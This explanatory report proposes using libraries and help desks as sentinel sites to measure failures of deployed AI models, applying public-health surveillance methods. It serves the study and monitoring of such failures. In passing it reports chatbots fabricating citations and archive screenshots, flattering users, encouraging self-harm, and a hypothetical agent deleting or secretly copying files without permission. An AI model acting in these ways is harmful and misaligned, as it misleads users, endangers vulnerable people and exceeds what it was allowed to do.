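# Libraries and help desks as sentinel sites for failures of deployed AI models

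## The idea and the public-health methods behind it

A sentinel site is an institution chosen to report every case of a defined kind that it sees, so that a few sites can show a wider trend. Health agencies track influenza this way, through a limited number of doctors' practices. The same method might work for failures of deployed AI models, meaning false or harmful outputs, or wrong actions, in ordinary use. Libraries and help desks are natural candidates because some people who act on a chatbot's false answer end up asking staff there for something that does not exist.

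In early 2023 a researcher asked the Library of Virginia for an academic article from the 1970s. Two staff members checked the printed journal, its digital version, online indexes, the article database JSTOR, the library catalogue WorldCat and some old printed bibliographies. The journal and issue were real, and the named author was a noted scholar of American legal history, but they couldn't find the article. One of them described the case on the library's blog, The UncommonWealth. The only place that cited the article was a 300-word history post on a news aggregator site, and two of the post's three sources were fictional. The librarian concluded from the post's repetitive and oddly disconnected prose that ChatGPT had written it. This inference is reasonable, because when the librarian asked ChatGPT for a piece on Ella Fitzgerald with citations, two of the four citations were wholly invented.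 If it is correct, the researcher could have got the false citation from the post without ever using a chatbot.

Fabricated references, which cite works or records that do not exist, have persisted. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 were fabricated in 2025 alone. Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that the Library of Virginia now attributes 15 percent of its emailed reference questions to ChatGPT.

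Under the proposal, a chosen set of libraries and help desks would record contacts prompted by AI failures on a common form, so that "we could not find it" means the same thing at every desk. Each site would also record the total number of questions it received in the same period. This denominator is needed because a busier library receives more questions of every kind. Suppose a library logs 6 requests for fabricated references among 400 questions in one week of March, and 9 among 900 in one week of October. The count has risen by half, but the share has fallen from 1.5 percent to 1 percent.

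### Why a raw count cannot measure risk

Much of the public record of AI failures consists of counts. The AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, both draw mainly on news reports. Two papers from 2026 identify the same trouble with such counts: Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, and Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. A count mixes three quantities, and their argument comes down to a multiplication:

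expected reports = uses × failure rate × reporting probability

Uses are the occasions on which people use a model during the period; epidemiologists would speak of exposure. The failure rate is the number of failures per use. The reporting probability is the chance that a failure ends up in the record. (The formula assumes at most one report per failure. An invented citation on a public web page can send several readers to several libraries, and then the last term becomes an average number of reports per failure.)

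Some made-up numbers show how badly a count can mislead:

| | Uses | Failure rate | Failures | Reporting probability | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000,000 | 2% | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| Second year, if publicity grows | 2,000,000 | 1% | 20,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 40 |
| Second year, if only use grows | 4,000,000 | 1% | 40,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 40 |

Reports double in both versions of the second year, although the models fail half as often per use. With more publicity, the number of failures stays the same, but people are twice as likely to report one. With more use, failures double because the extra use outweighs the improvement in the models. Someone who sees only that reports rose from 20 to 40 cannot tell which of these happened, or whether use and reporting stayed the same and the models failed twice as often per use. Reports can also fall while the models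 get worse. If the failure rate doubles to 4 percent on a million uses, but staff lose interest and log only one failure in 4,000, reports fall from 20 to 10.

As a real example, Mengesha and colleagues consider conversations in which people in the United States turn to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that the chatbot encouraged those thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations on the subject increased faster, from about 4 million to about 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from roughly 60 percent to a third. Over the same two years, matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from 8 to 77. Most were duplicates or general stories about chatbots and self-harm. With those removed, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

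The estimates depend heavily on figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT, which Mengesha and colleagues extend to every other chatbot. In their own uncertainty calculation, the reading "more use, less harm per use" gets only about 59 percent of the weight. Still, it would be hard to get anything like the estimated trend from the figures 8 and 77. Driverless cars allow a cleaner check because California obliges companies to report collisions. Abraham and colleagues found that press-based incident counts barely tracked those reported collisions.

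A fixed panel of sentinel sites is meant to keep the probability that a failure gets reported steady. If the same institutions look for the same thing in the same way every week, that probability may stay roughly constant, in which case it cancels out when one period's reports are divided by another's. A rise of a fifth in reports then means that failures rose by about a fifth, even if nobody knows what fraction of failures the sites catch. Mengesha and colleagues rely on the same cancellation when they trust trends more than absolute numbers.

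The condition is hard to meet, though. Librarians get better at recognising invented citations, and readers may learn to check a reference before they ask for it. Either change would alter the reporting probability even if the models stayed the same. The site's denominator corrects for a busier library, but it does not measure how many people consulted a chatbot that week, which is needed to calculate a failure rate per use.

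### Four kinds of surveillance

Public health has had to live with incomplete reporting for a long time, and its main methods differ in who does the looking.

Passive reporting means collecting whatever reports people choose to send, with no fixed set of reporters. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) in the United States works largely this way. It is meant to catch patterns such as an excess of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Passive reporting is cheap, covers everyone in principle, and can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. Its weakness is that the probability of a case being reported is unknown and can jump with news coverage.

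In active surveillance, the agency searches for cases itself. Polio programmes send officers into hospitals to look for children with sudden limp paralysis, and laboratories test the children's stool for the virus. This method suits diseases close to eradication, where one missed case matters, but it takes a great deal of staff time.

In sentinel surveillance, health officials try to find every case at a few sites rather than in the whole population. For influenza in the United States, participating clinics report each week how many patients they saw and how many of them had a fever and a cough or sore throat. Officials can then track the share of patients with these symptoms from week to week at modest cost. The method works poorly for rare events and for people who never visit a participating clinic.

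Syndromic surveillance tracks early signs of illness in near real time, before anyone has confirmed a case. In England, health officials monitor calls to the national telephone advice line, and a rise in calls about vomiting can point to norovirus before laboratory results arrive. These early signals include false alarms, since many things cause vomiting.

The library proposal combines sentinel and syndromic surveillance. Like the influenza clinics, the sites are fixed and report a denominator, but staff at first see only a symptom, a request that nobody can fill. The two librarians in Virginia searched at length before either suspected a chatbot. That was reasonable, since most such requests come from a typo or a faulty memory. A reader once asked one of them for "Chicago in Black and White" but meant *The Devil in the White City*.

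Whatever method they use, epidemiologists distinguish incidence, the number of new cases in a population over a period, from prevalence, the share of the population that has the condition at a given moment. When conditions are steady, the number of cases at any moment is roughly the number of new cases per month multiplied by the average number of months a case lasts.

The distinction also applies to AI failures, because some of them last. A user may spot a wrong answer at once, but an invented citation in a published paper or web page stays there until somebody removes it. If models add 100 fabricated references a month to some body of text and each remains for two months, about 200 are in circulation at any time. If the models improve and add only 50 a month, but each remains for six months, the total settles at about 300. Readers would then encounter more fabrications even though the models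 produce fewer. A library's weekly tally measures the incidence of contacts, which come from both new and old failures.

### Who has carried these methods over to AI

The use of public-health methods to monitor AI started in medicine. Peter Embi, a specialist in medical informatics, has argued for "algorithmovigilance", by analogy with pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs for adverse effects after they reach patients. Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an Algorithmovigilance Movement* reported the case for it.

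More recent work goes beyond hospitals. Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes that institutions compress every exchange between a professional and an AI model into eight standard fields, including what the expert asked, what the model recommended and whether the expert overrode it. The paper is conceptual, and its claims about whole populations remain untested. The method also requires an evidence base, a written policy and an accountable reviewer, so it doesn't cover a reader using a chatbot at home. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats AI as an exposure, like smoking or diet, that researchers can measure in groups of people whose health they follow over years.

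Abraham and colleagues come closest to surveillance in the ordinary sense. They sort each type of incident into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". Raw counts for deepfakes surged in 2023, but after adjusting for media attention and the availability of tools, they place the turning point in March 2022. They measured availability by the number of stars that software projects had collected on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars reflect programmers' interest more than how many people made deepfakes. They conclude that no statistical procedure is good enough alone, and that a panel of experts should declare the phase.

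*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) automatically sorts large numbers of social media posts to identify emerging AI harms. Like syndromic surveillance, this provides fast, early but unconfirmed signals. However, what people post depends heavily on what will interest others, and a complaint about a missing article on legal history is unlikely to spread widely.

### What governments have been urged to collect

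In *Safe beyond sale*, published in June, Stein and Dunlop (2024) complained that governments mostly did not know whether their own courts or utilities were using AI. In a fuller paper later that year, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) urged governments to gather and link three kinds of information: how companies build models into products and which industries adopt them, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. They listed data that officials could start requesting from companies, such as the number of users, the amount of use by sector and region, and the purposes of requests. They suggested that governments start tracking incidents cheaply by watching public channels, and later set up an ombudsman for citizens' reports or require reporting of major incidents.

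The list was sensible, but it included nothing to measure the reporting probability in the three-factor equation. Company data would supply the number of uses, and incident reports would supply the left-hand side.

In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued for a system through which developers and users report adverse events. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a brief published the same month by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), argued that such a system could start small and would not necessarily require a large new agency.

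So far, laws that require reporting of AI failures cover only severe cases. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had rules requiring reports of AI incidents, with New York's taking effect in 2027. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the thresholds. A "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act involves death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's law concerns catastrophic risk, stolen model weights and loss of control. A journal article invented by an AI model would ordinarily fall under none of these.

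The gap matters most for harms that are small and widely spread. Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers may be unable to detect such incidents and then depend entirely on reports from the people affected. They also note that other high-risk industries routinely track near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, takes a similar view. It calls the methods of monitoring after deployment "nascent", and participants in NIST's workshops complained that incident monitoring depends on news coverage.

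### Where the proposal stands

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no sentinel network of libraries or help desks for AI failures, and no published pilot or plan for one, though some library or support team may keep a private tally. What follows is therefore a design based on methods that work for disease surveillance and on scattered observations by librarians and support staff.

The closest published proposal is *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which uses VAERS as one of its models. Members of the public would report bad experiences with a particular AI system, an administrator would pool the reports over time, and certain patterns in the pool would trigger action. Dai and colleagues know of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Their opening example shows that even disorganised complaints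 can lead a company to withdraw an update. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o about a week after release, once enough users had posted about its flattery and dangerous advice.

Their scheme relies on people who feel that something has gone wrong and connect it with an AI system. The researcher who wrote to the Library of Virginia could not do that, because the citation looked plausible and named a real journal and a real scholar. It took two librarians to establish that the article did not exist, and a sentinel network would ask people in their position to make the report.

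## Which model failures reach libraries and help desks

Most false answers from AI models never reach a librarian or support worker. A false answer gets there only if the user believes it, needs something that depends on it, such as the full text of a cited article, and asks a library or help desk for help. Staff must then notice that the request is based on a false answer.

Failures drop out at every step, so the reporting probability in the earlier formula is really a product of smaller probabilities. With made-up numbers:

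| Step | Share that continues | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a false answer | | 100,000 |
| The user believes it | 60% | 60,000 |
| The user needs something that depends on it | 5% | 3,000 |
| The user asks an institution | 10% | 300 |
| Staff notice | 50% | 150 |

Out of 100,000 false answers, staff would recognise 150, or about one in 670, and they would still have to record them. Nobody seems to have measured these shares for any large group of users, and they surely differ between kinds of failure. Some studies give an idea of what happens at individual steps.

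### From a false answer to a request

How often a model errs depends heavily on the tool. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026), 13 health librarians asked six AI tools for articles on two medical topics. They could find no trace of 70 percent of ChatGPT's citations. The figure was 63 percent for Gemini, 42 for Copilot, 27 for Claude and 3 for Perplexity, while OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, invented none. The librarians ran the test in August and September 2024, mostly on free versions, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's models, but the spread between tools matters more here. If a library's readers had switched from ChatGPT to Perplexity that autumn, requests for invented articles could have fallen steeply without any model improving.

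All the invented titles in that test looked relevant to the topic, which helps to explain why people believe them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 87 percent of researchers said they always verify citations from an AI model, yet 42 percent said they copied reference entries without checking them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29 percent gave both answers. The best outcome for a user is to check an invented citation, find nothing and discard it, but that failure is not counted.

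Patrons can ask a library for an item a chatbot recommended without being fully convinced that it exists. AskAway's *How to Handle AI Generated References*, a guide for staff of a Canadian chat service that answers library questions, describes patrons who say openly that a chatbot recommended the item. They may have failed to find it themselves and hope that someone better at searching will succeed.

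The largest loss probably comes at the next step, because most false answers leave the user needing nothing more. Someone who asks for the date of a treaty and gets the wrong year just writes it down. A citation is unusual because it points to a work that somebody may want to read, but many people cite works without obtaining them. Researchers who cited the nonexistent works that Yin counted in scientific papers cannot have read them, and most presumably never asked a library for a copy. Moderators and editors did not need the full text either. Yin estimates that 78.8 percent of nonexistent citations passed moderation on the preprint server arXiv. Among biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3 percent of the nonexistent references remained in the published version.

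A reference of this kind can still reach a library later, through a reader. Retraction Watch, a site that follows errors and misconduct in research, reported such a case in March 2026. A psychologist at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England wanted two references from a paper on mental health after bowel surgery. The hospital's librarian, Jessica Waite, looked up the journal issues and found different articles in them. She then checked the paper's whole reference list and found that 12 of the 14 references did not exist. The paper's author acknowledged using AI tools while drafting it. The psychologist had only read the paper, which was in a reputable journal. A tally of contacts at the hospital library would count this request once, even though it uncovered 12 fabricated references.

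People who want the item may also never write to anyone. They may instead give up, pick another source, or ask the chatbot again. Some may suspect that the archive is hiding the item. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archive historians use heavily, states in its *Important notice* that a missing reference does not mean that the organisation is withholding information. A reader who suspects concealment might complain or stop asking.

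Finally, failures that reach the desk can go unrecognized. AskAway's guide gives the example of a patron who asked for "The African American Dream: A Conceptual Framework", supposedly in the *Journal of African American Studies* for June 2009. The journal, the volume and issue numbers, and the scholar named as author are all real, but the article does not exist. Some patrons never mention that an AI tool was involved. Futurism quotes a librarian who searched without success for three of a student's citations before asking where the list came from. The student admitted the source only then.

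A convincing fabrication is therefore more likely to fool users, which brings more requests to the desk, but it is also harder for staff to recognise. Suppose users believe 40 percent of crude fabrications and staff recognise half of those that reach them. If users believe 80 percent of convincing fabrications and staff recognise a quarter, the site records 200 cases per thousand fabrications of either kind (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2), even though the convincing ones have misled twice as many people.

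### What libraries have observed

The closest thing to a measurement is still the Library of Virginia's 15 percent. As Vergano reported in December 2025, this is the share of emailed reference questions that a chatbot appears to have generated, and only some of those contain invented citations. If the library received 200 emailed questions in a month, 30 would come from chatbots. It would have 10 cases (5 percent of emailed questions) if a third of those 30 asked for something nonexistent, but only 3 (1.5 percent) if a tenth did. What the library has disclosed is consistent with either rate.

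The share of emails with fabricated references could also be higher than 15 percent. The Library of Virginia noted that whoever uploaded the web post behind the missing law article had not disclosed any use of AI. A reader who takes a fabricated citation from such a page may ask about it in an email written in ordinary prose, and staff who look for chatbot-written questions would not count that email.

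In a 2026 blog post, the Library of Virginia described a growing number of emailed questions that seem to come from people using AI chat tools. These questions often cite materials that don't exist, including historical documents that the chatbot wrongly attributed to the library's own collection. Requests for such documents take longer to settle than requests for articles, because a published article leaves traces in indexes and other libraries' catalogues, while a letter or deed may exist only in one box. Sarah Falls, who heads the library's work with researchers, told Vergano that proving a unique record doesn't exist is much harder.

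The ICRC's archivists describe the same problem. Their notice lists invented catalogue numbers, invented descriptions of documents and references to platforms that never existed. Vergano's examples include a *Journal of International Relief* and an "International Humanitarian Digital Repository". heise online's *AI*, a German report on the notice, counted the ICRC among a growing number of institutions that have spoken publicly about such requests. The notice shows that the ICRC considered the problem worth a public warning, but it contains no numbers to show how large the problem is.

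Chatbots can even supply fake evidence that a record exists. According to Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *My ‘methodology’ was a series of errors*, the family historian Lyn James asked Gemini for help tracing an old English will and received a fake record and fake screenshots of the UK National Archives' website. A reader with such a screenshot has good reason to think that the archive has the document and that the staff haven't looked hard enough.

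Michigan librarians told WKAR, the local public broadcaster, much the same in January 2026. In *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*, Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at Michigan State University's libraries, says that before ChatGPT she could be fairly certain that a citation someone sent her existed somewhere, even if it was hard to get. She no longer can, and the fakes have become harder to spot. She also says some people now arrive with an answer and ask the library to verify it. These requests could matter a great deal to a sentinel network because they might expose false claims of any kind, not just missing articles. The AI Incident Database lists the story as a single report, although the story describes a rising number of requests at several desks.

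Only one study based on asking library staff about this directly has results, and it is small. For *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, published by the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA), Jinio and Lastimosa analysed 19 comments that library workers left in April 2026 on Reddit threads the researchers had started. They sorted the comments into four themes: reference work as "verification and repair", changes in workflow, trust in librarians as mediators, and selective use of AI by staff. The commenters came from academic, public, science and archival settings, so the experience isn't peculiar to one kind of library. However, people with a story to tell are the ones who answer such threads, and 19 comments can't show how common the experience is.

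Other accounts point the same way but also give few figures. The San Diego State University Library's help page *What is an AI hallucination?* reports that staff "often" meet students looking for items that do not exist. Eddie Kristan, a public reference librarian, says in 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books* that such requests began in late 2022 and grew in the summer of 2025, after two newspapers published an AI-written reading list with invented titles. Ojala (2026) had expected requests for nonexistent articles to fall as readers learned about the problem, but admits in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem* that this was wrong and that the "requests keep coming."

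Requests for fabricated items should be easiest to count in interlibrary loan, the service by which one library obtains a book or article from another for a user, because every request already has a form, a date and an outcome. The University of Essex asks readers who have used AI to check that a work exists before requesting it, since staff otherwise waste significant time searching. However, no library appears to have published how many of its failed loan requests were for fabricated items.

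A survey by Laird, Marrese and Williams (2025), librarians at SUNY Brockport and the University of Utah, could have filled part of this gap. They invited academic library workers to describe their experience with requests for nonexistent articles, using one questionnaire for interlibrary loan staff and another for reference staff. Both closed on September 17, 2025, but as of early December 2026 the librarians do not appear to have published results. Any results would rely on staff memory, which tends to favour recent and annoying cases over typical ones.

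The accounts come from very different institutions in several countries, and all involve requests for things that don't exist. They are enough evidence to accept that fabricated references reach libraries regularly, but not to say whether a typical library receives one such request a month or ten a day.

### Help desks that receive other companies' failures

Software companies get users looking for nonexistent features, much as libraries get requests for nonexistent articles. Soundslice makes a program that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that people can play back and edit. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Soundslice co-founder Holovaty (2025) describes finding odd images in the error logs. Users were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that contained tablature, a rough way of writing guitar music in plain text. Soundslice had never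 supported this kind of tablature. The uploads puzzled Holovaty for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT and found that it was sending people to Soundslice to hear the tablature played.

PC Gamer reports Holovaty's estimate that users uploaded 5 to 10 such images a day for a month or two. That is about 150 to 600 uploads, all resulting from the same false claim. The AI Incident Database lists Holovaty's post as one report.

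Holovaty found the pattern in error logs, and a help desk that recorded only complaints might have missed most of it. He could also connect the uploads with ChatGPT fairly easily, because they were pictures of ChatGPT. If users had typed the tablature in by hand, he would have seen a stream of errors with no obvious cause.

In the end, Soundslice built the feature, which made ChatGPT's claim true. The number of recorded contacts about nonexistent features would have dropped to zero that month, and someone who saw only the record might have credited OpenAI with a fix.

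The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet, receive reports of security flaws and for a time paid rewards for real ones. During 2025, people sent them large numbers of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. These failures arrive more directly than they do at a library, because people submit the model's false answer itself instead of asking for something based on it. Whether the reporter believes the claim may also matter little, since someone hoping for a reward can send it unchecked and lose nothing if it is wrong.

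Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, added a form on which reporters had to declare any use of AI. According to LWN, a news site for Linux and open-source software, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the project shut down the reward scheme on February 1, 2026. What happened next, discussed below, is relevant to whether the mix of failures is changing. Curl also comes closer than any library here to keeping sentinel data. Stenberg's slides chart the project's "AI slop rate" and the share of reports that turn out to describe real vulnerabilities, that is, cases over a denominator.

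Public agencies have also noticed AI-written correspondence, but they mostly can't count it. When asked how many of the freedom-of-information requests it receives were written with AI, the UK's National Archives replied that it had no way of knowing. Outside observers can learn somewhat more from the wording of requests. *Generative AI and FOI*, foimonkey's analysis of British requests, reports that the phrase "statutory timeframe" appears in 0.02 percent of those from 2008 to 2023 and in 2.1 percent of those from the first half of 2025. This is decent evidence that people use chatbots to write to public bodies, but not that the chatbots are failing. A chatbot can draft a good request, so a desk that counted chatbot prose as a sign of failure would mostly be measuring how popular chatbots are.

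Workplace IT desks and consumer or legal advice lines probably get questions caused by model failures too. An employee may ask IT to switch on a menu option that a chatbot made up, and a tenant may call an advice line about a deadline that isn't in any statute. These examples are guesses, so a pilot at these services would first have to find out whether staff get such questions at all.

### When a desk's own chatbot fails

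All these desks were dealing with errors in somebody else's product. Many organisations now have their own chatbots, and customers bring those chatbots' mistakes directly to them. Air Canada's website chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. He asked for the money, the airline refused, and in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay him compensation.

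A company in this position can look up what its chatbot wrote. It also knows how many conversations the chatbot had, the denominator that Soundslice lacked. The public library in Virginia Beach, for example, has a chatbot for questions about opening hours, policies and services, and the Library of Virginia reports that it gets more than 110,000 engagements a month. If staff traced a hypothetical 11 complaints in a month to its wrong answers, they could report about one complaint per 10,000 engagements, a rate that no library can calculate for ChatGPT.

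When a company's own chatbot makes an error, the company at fault would also be the one reporting it, and it has an obvious reason to keep quiet. The chatbot may be wrong because someone forgot to update a policy page, and that error affects only the company's customers, while a false claim from a general-purpose model can send people to many different desks. A total that combined the two kinds of error would be hard to interpret, so a sentinel record should state whose model made the error.

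### Whether the mix is changing

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in citations from AI models: fabrications, where the paper does not exist, and metadata mismatches, where the paper exists but the model gets its title, first author, year, journal or link wrong. A library search for a fabricated paper fails. When theceited paper exists, the librarian usually finds it and the reader leaves satisfied, and the error looks like the human mistakes that libraries have always corrected. For example, one of the four sources ChatGPT gave on Ella Fitzgerald had the right author and title but the wrong publisher, so a reader who requested it would have received the book.

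There are signs that errors have moved from fabrication towards mismatch. An early comparison by Walters and Wilder in 2023, summarised in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 percent of its citations and GPT-4 only 18 percent. Of the citations to real works, 43 percent and 24 percent respectively had substantive errors. Per 100 citations, this works out as follows:

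| | Fabricated | Real, with errors | Correct | Fabricated share of all faulty citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55 | 19 | 26 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 20 | 62 | 48% |

The newer model made about half as many faulty citations. Fabrications, which a library would notice, fell by two-thirds, but the number of less noticeable mismatches barely changed, so a sentinel site would have overstated the improvement. *Hallucitation in scientific writing* (2025) describes a similar shift from GPT-3.5, which often invented whole sources, to GPT-4o, which introduced subtler errors such as the wrong journal. It found no significant difference in overall accuracy.

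Later evidence suggests that fabricated references had not disappeared by 2026. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, tested citations in neurocritical care, the treatment of severe brain injury and stroke. Fabrications made up 27 percent of the references from the GPT model and 50 percent of those from Grok. Most of the GPT model's faulty references were garbled versions of real papers, and 39 percent were fabricated, compared with 68 percent of Grok's. The subject is narrow, so models may do worse on it than usual, and the strongest models have changed again since. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, from March 2026, accepts industry reports that the rate has dropped for some tools but considers the problem unlikely to go away completely.

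A lower error rate per answer may not reduce requests at the desk, since use may grow faster than the rate falls. The Library of Virginia says in one post that outright falsehoods may be less common than in the early days, but that questions citing nonexistent items are increasing. Yin found that the excess of unmatched references was still growing in August 2025, the last month of the data, and that the steepest rise began only in mid-2024. Invented references already in print will also keep producing requests, regardless of how current models perform.

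The change at curl was sudden. After the reward scheme ended and the project returned to its old reporting platform in March 2026, Stenberg found that junk reports were no longer a problem. Reports arrived at about double the 2025 rate, and almost all were written with some help from AI. Of these reports, 15 to 16 percent described confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at or above the 2024 level. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from May in which Stenberg puts the volume at more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

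Some of this improvement may be due to the end of the reward, which removed the motive for people who had sent rubbish in the hope of money. But when Stenberg informally asked other open-source projects, the maintainers of more than twenty, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend. They can't all have ended a reward scheme that winter, so better tools are the more likely main cause. At curl, the share of contacts written with AI rose to nearly all of them, while the share containing an AI failure collapsed. Because the two shares can move in opposite directions, the Library of Virginia's 15 percent should be read as a failure rate only with caution.

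Libraries may not follow the same pattern. A model with access to a program's source code can test a suspected flaw before anyone reports it. Models that search the web while answering can likewise check citations of published articles against a catalogue, but they cannot do this for an uncatalogued letter in an archive. If models keep improving, requests for invented journal articles should decline first, and requests for invented archival records should last longer. Even a small network could test this prediction.

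### Failures that nobody notices

Users bring a failure to a desk only when something outside the conversation exposes it, such as a book missing from the shelf, a menu without the promised option, or an airline that won't pay. Until then, they have no reason to ask for help. A better-hidden error therefore produces fewer contacts, even if it does more damage. Suppose a chatbot cites a real article that doesn't support the claim attached to it. The library supplies the article, both parties consider the matter closed, and only a reader who checks the article against the claim could discover the error.

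Flattery is among the failures least likely to reach a library or help desk. The Library of Virginia warns that AI tools tend to agree with their users, which can cloud judgement or confirm what people already think. Someone who hears that a weak business plan is excellent has no specific claim to look up and, because the answer is pleasant, little reason to question it. If the business fails a year later, the owner may ask a debt adviser for help, but neither of them is likely to connect the failure to the chatbot.

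Private harms rarely reach these sites for another reason. Someone whose thoughts of self-harm were encouraged by a chatbot may know that something is wrong, but is unlikely to report it to a reference desk or a software company's support line. A crisis line or a doctor's practice might hear of it, but under much stricter confidentiality rules than a library's. The gap between the few individual cases in the OECD monitor and the estimated number of such conversations suggests that very little of this becomes public.

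Wrong instructions from chatbots do reach help desks, but users report the resulting fault rather than the instructions. If a chatbot tells someone to change the wrong setting and the printer stops working, the user reports a broken printer. The support worker repairs it and logs an ordinary fault, unless somebody asks what the user did beforehand and why.

AI agents are models that take actions, such as sending messages or editing files, on a user's behalf. Whether their failures reach a help desk depends largely on whether users notice the effects. An employee whose agent deletes a shared folder without permission will probably call the IT desk within the hour. If the agent copies the same folder to an outside service, everything still works and nobody calls, even though this could easily be more serious. An organisation would have to find the copying in the agent's own logs, which is a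 job for security staff rather than the help desk.

The ratings below are judgements about libraries and ordinary help desks. Observed cases support only the ratings for fabricated references and for invented features or policies. The other ratings are based on reasoning about how a failure would reach a library or help desk.

| Type of failure | What could bring it to a desk | Likely visibility |
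|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | A reader asks for an item that staff cannot find | High when the reader wants the full text; low when an author merely cites it |
| Invented features or policies | A user tries the feature or claims the benefit, and it doesn't work | High at the company concerned; almost none elsewhere |
| Wrong instructions | Something breaks, or an office rejects a form | Moderate, but the contact resembles ordinary user error |
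| Flattery | A bad decision leads to a problem much later | Very low |
| Private harm | The person seeks help, usually from a doctor, a crisis line or a friend | Very low at libraries and software desks |
| Unauthorised agent actions | Files disappear, or unexpected charges or messages turn up | High when the damage is obvious; very low when everything still works |

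## Deciding what counts as a case

Counts from different sites are comparable only if staff at every site use the same case definition, the written criteria for deciding whether an inquiry is a suspected, probable or confirmed case. Health agencies grade cases this way because doctors should report possible measles before the laboratory result arrives. Nobody appears to have published a case definition for AI failures seen at libraries or help desks, so the one below is a proposal. It starts with fabricated references, the failure that libraries have described best.

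Eddie Kristan, the public librarian who receives requests for invented books, already checks requests in stages. He told 404 Media that he searches his library's catalogue by title and then WorldCat. If neither lists the title, he gets suspicious, although zines, broadcasts and other ephemeral items often go uncatalogued. Sometimes he then traces the title to a platform such as Kindle Direct Publishing, where some AI-written books are published. A request for such a book would not count as a case here, because the book exists. In other instances, the patron tells him that the title came from a chatbot.

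| Level | Fabricated reference at a library | Invented feature, policy or instruction at a help desk |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | Staff can't find the item in the catalogue | Front-line staff can't find it in the product or the help pages |
| Probable | Staff can't find it in a fixed list of wider indexes, and the request shows a typical sign of fabrication | A specialist finds no trace of it in current or past versions, and the request shows a typical sign of fabrication |
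| Confirmed | Staff have looked where the item would have to be, and the user names an AI source | The team responsible says it never existed, and the user names or shows an AI answer |

The first level, the suspected case, is deliberately crude. Readers often ask for real books that their library doesn't own, which is why interlibrary loan exists. A loan request should therefore count as a suspected case only when a library that ought to have the item can't find it as cited.

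For the second level, the network would have to name the indexes, such as WorldCat for books and Crossref (a registry of published articles) for papers, and list the signs. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for citation-checking tools, describes 14 types of faulty citation that could supply such a list. These types include real authors paired with an invented title, a future publication date, and a working DOI (a permanent link to an article) that leads to a different paper.

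A suspicious citation is also more likely to be fabricated if nobody can find other items in the same reference list. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) automatically checked references from 17,842 language technology papers against several databases, then manually checked the 2,950 papers with at least one unmatched title. Only 295 of these (10 percent) contained a fabricated reference. The share was 5 percent among papers with one unmatched title, 41 percent among those with three and 61 percent among those with four. A scanning error or a gap in a database can affect one reference, but rarely affects several in the same list. Staff who receive a single suspicious citation should therefore ask to see the list it came from.

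### Proving that something does not exist

Emilia Marcyk of Michigan State University told WKAR that she can't definitively prove that a reference doesn't exist. She can only say where a real article would be and that it isn't there. This is a workable standard for the third level, because a citation to a journal article includes a volume and issue, and a librarian can check that issue's table of contents.

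With the standard, staff also know when to stop searching. In the Library of Virginia's *The Case of the Phantom Article* (2023), librarians even searched the endnotes of other books by the supposed author. Few desks could do that for every request, and if some did while others stopped at the table of contents, their counts would differ for that reason alone.

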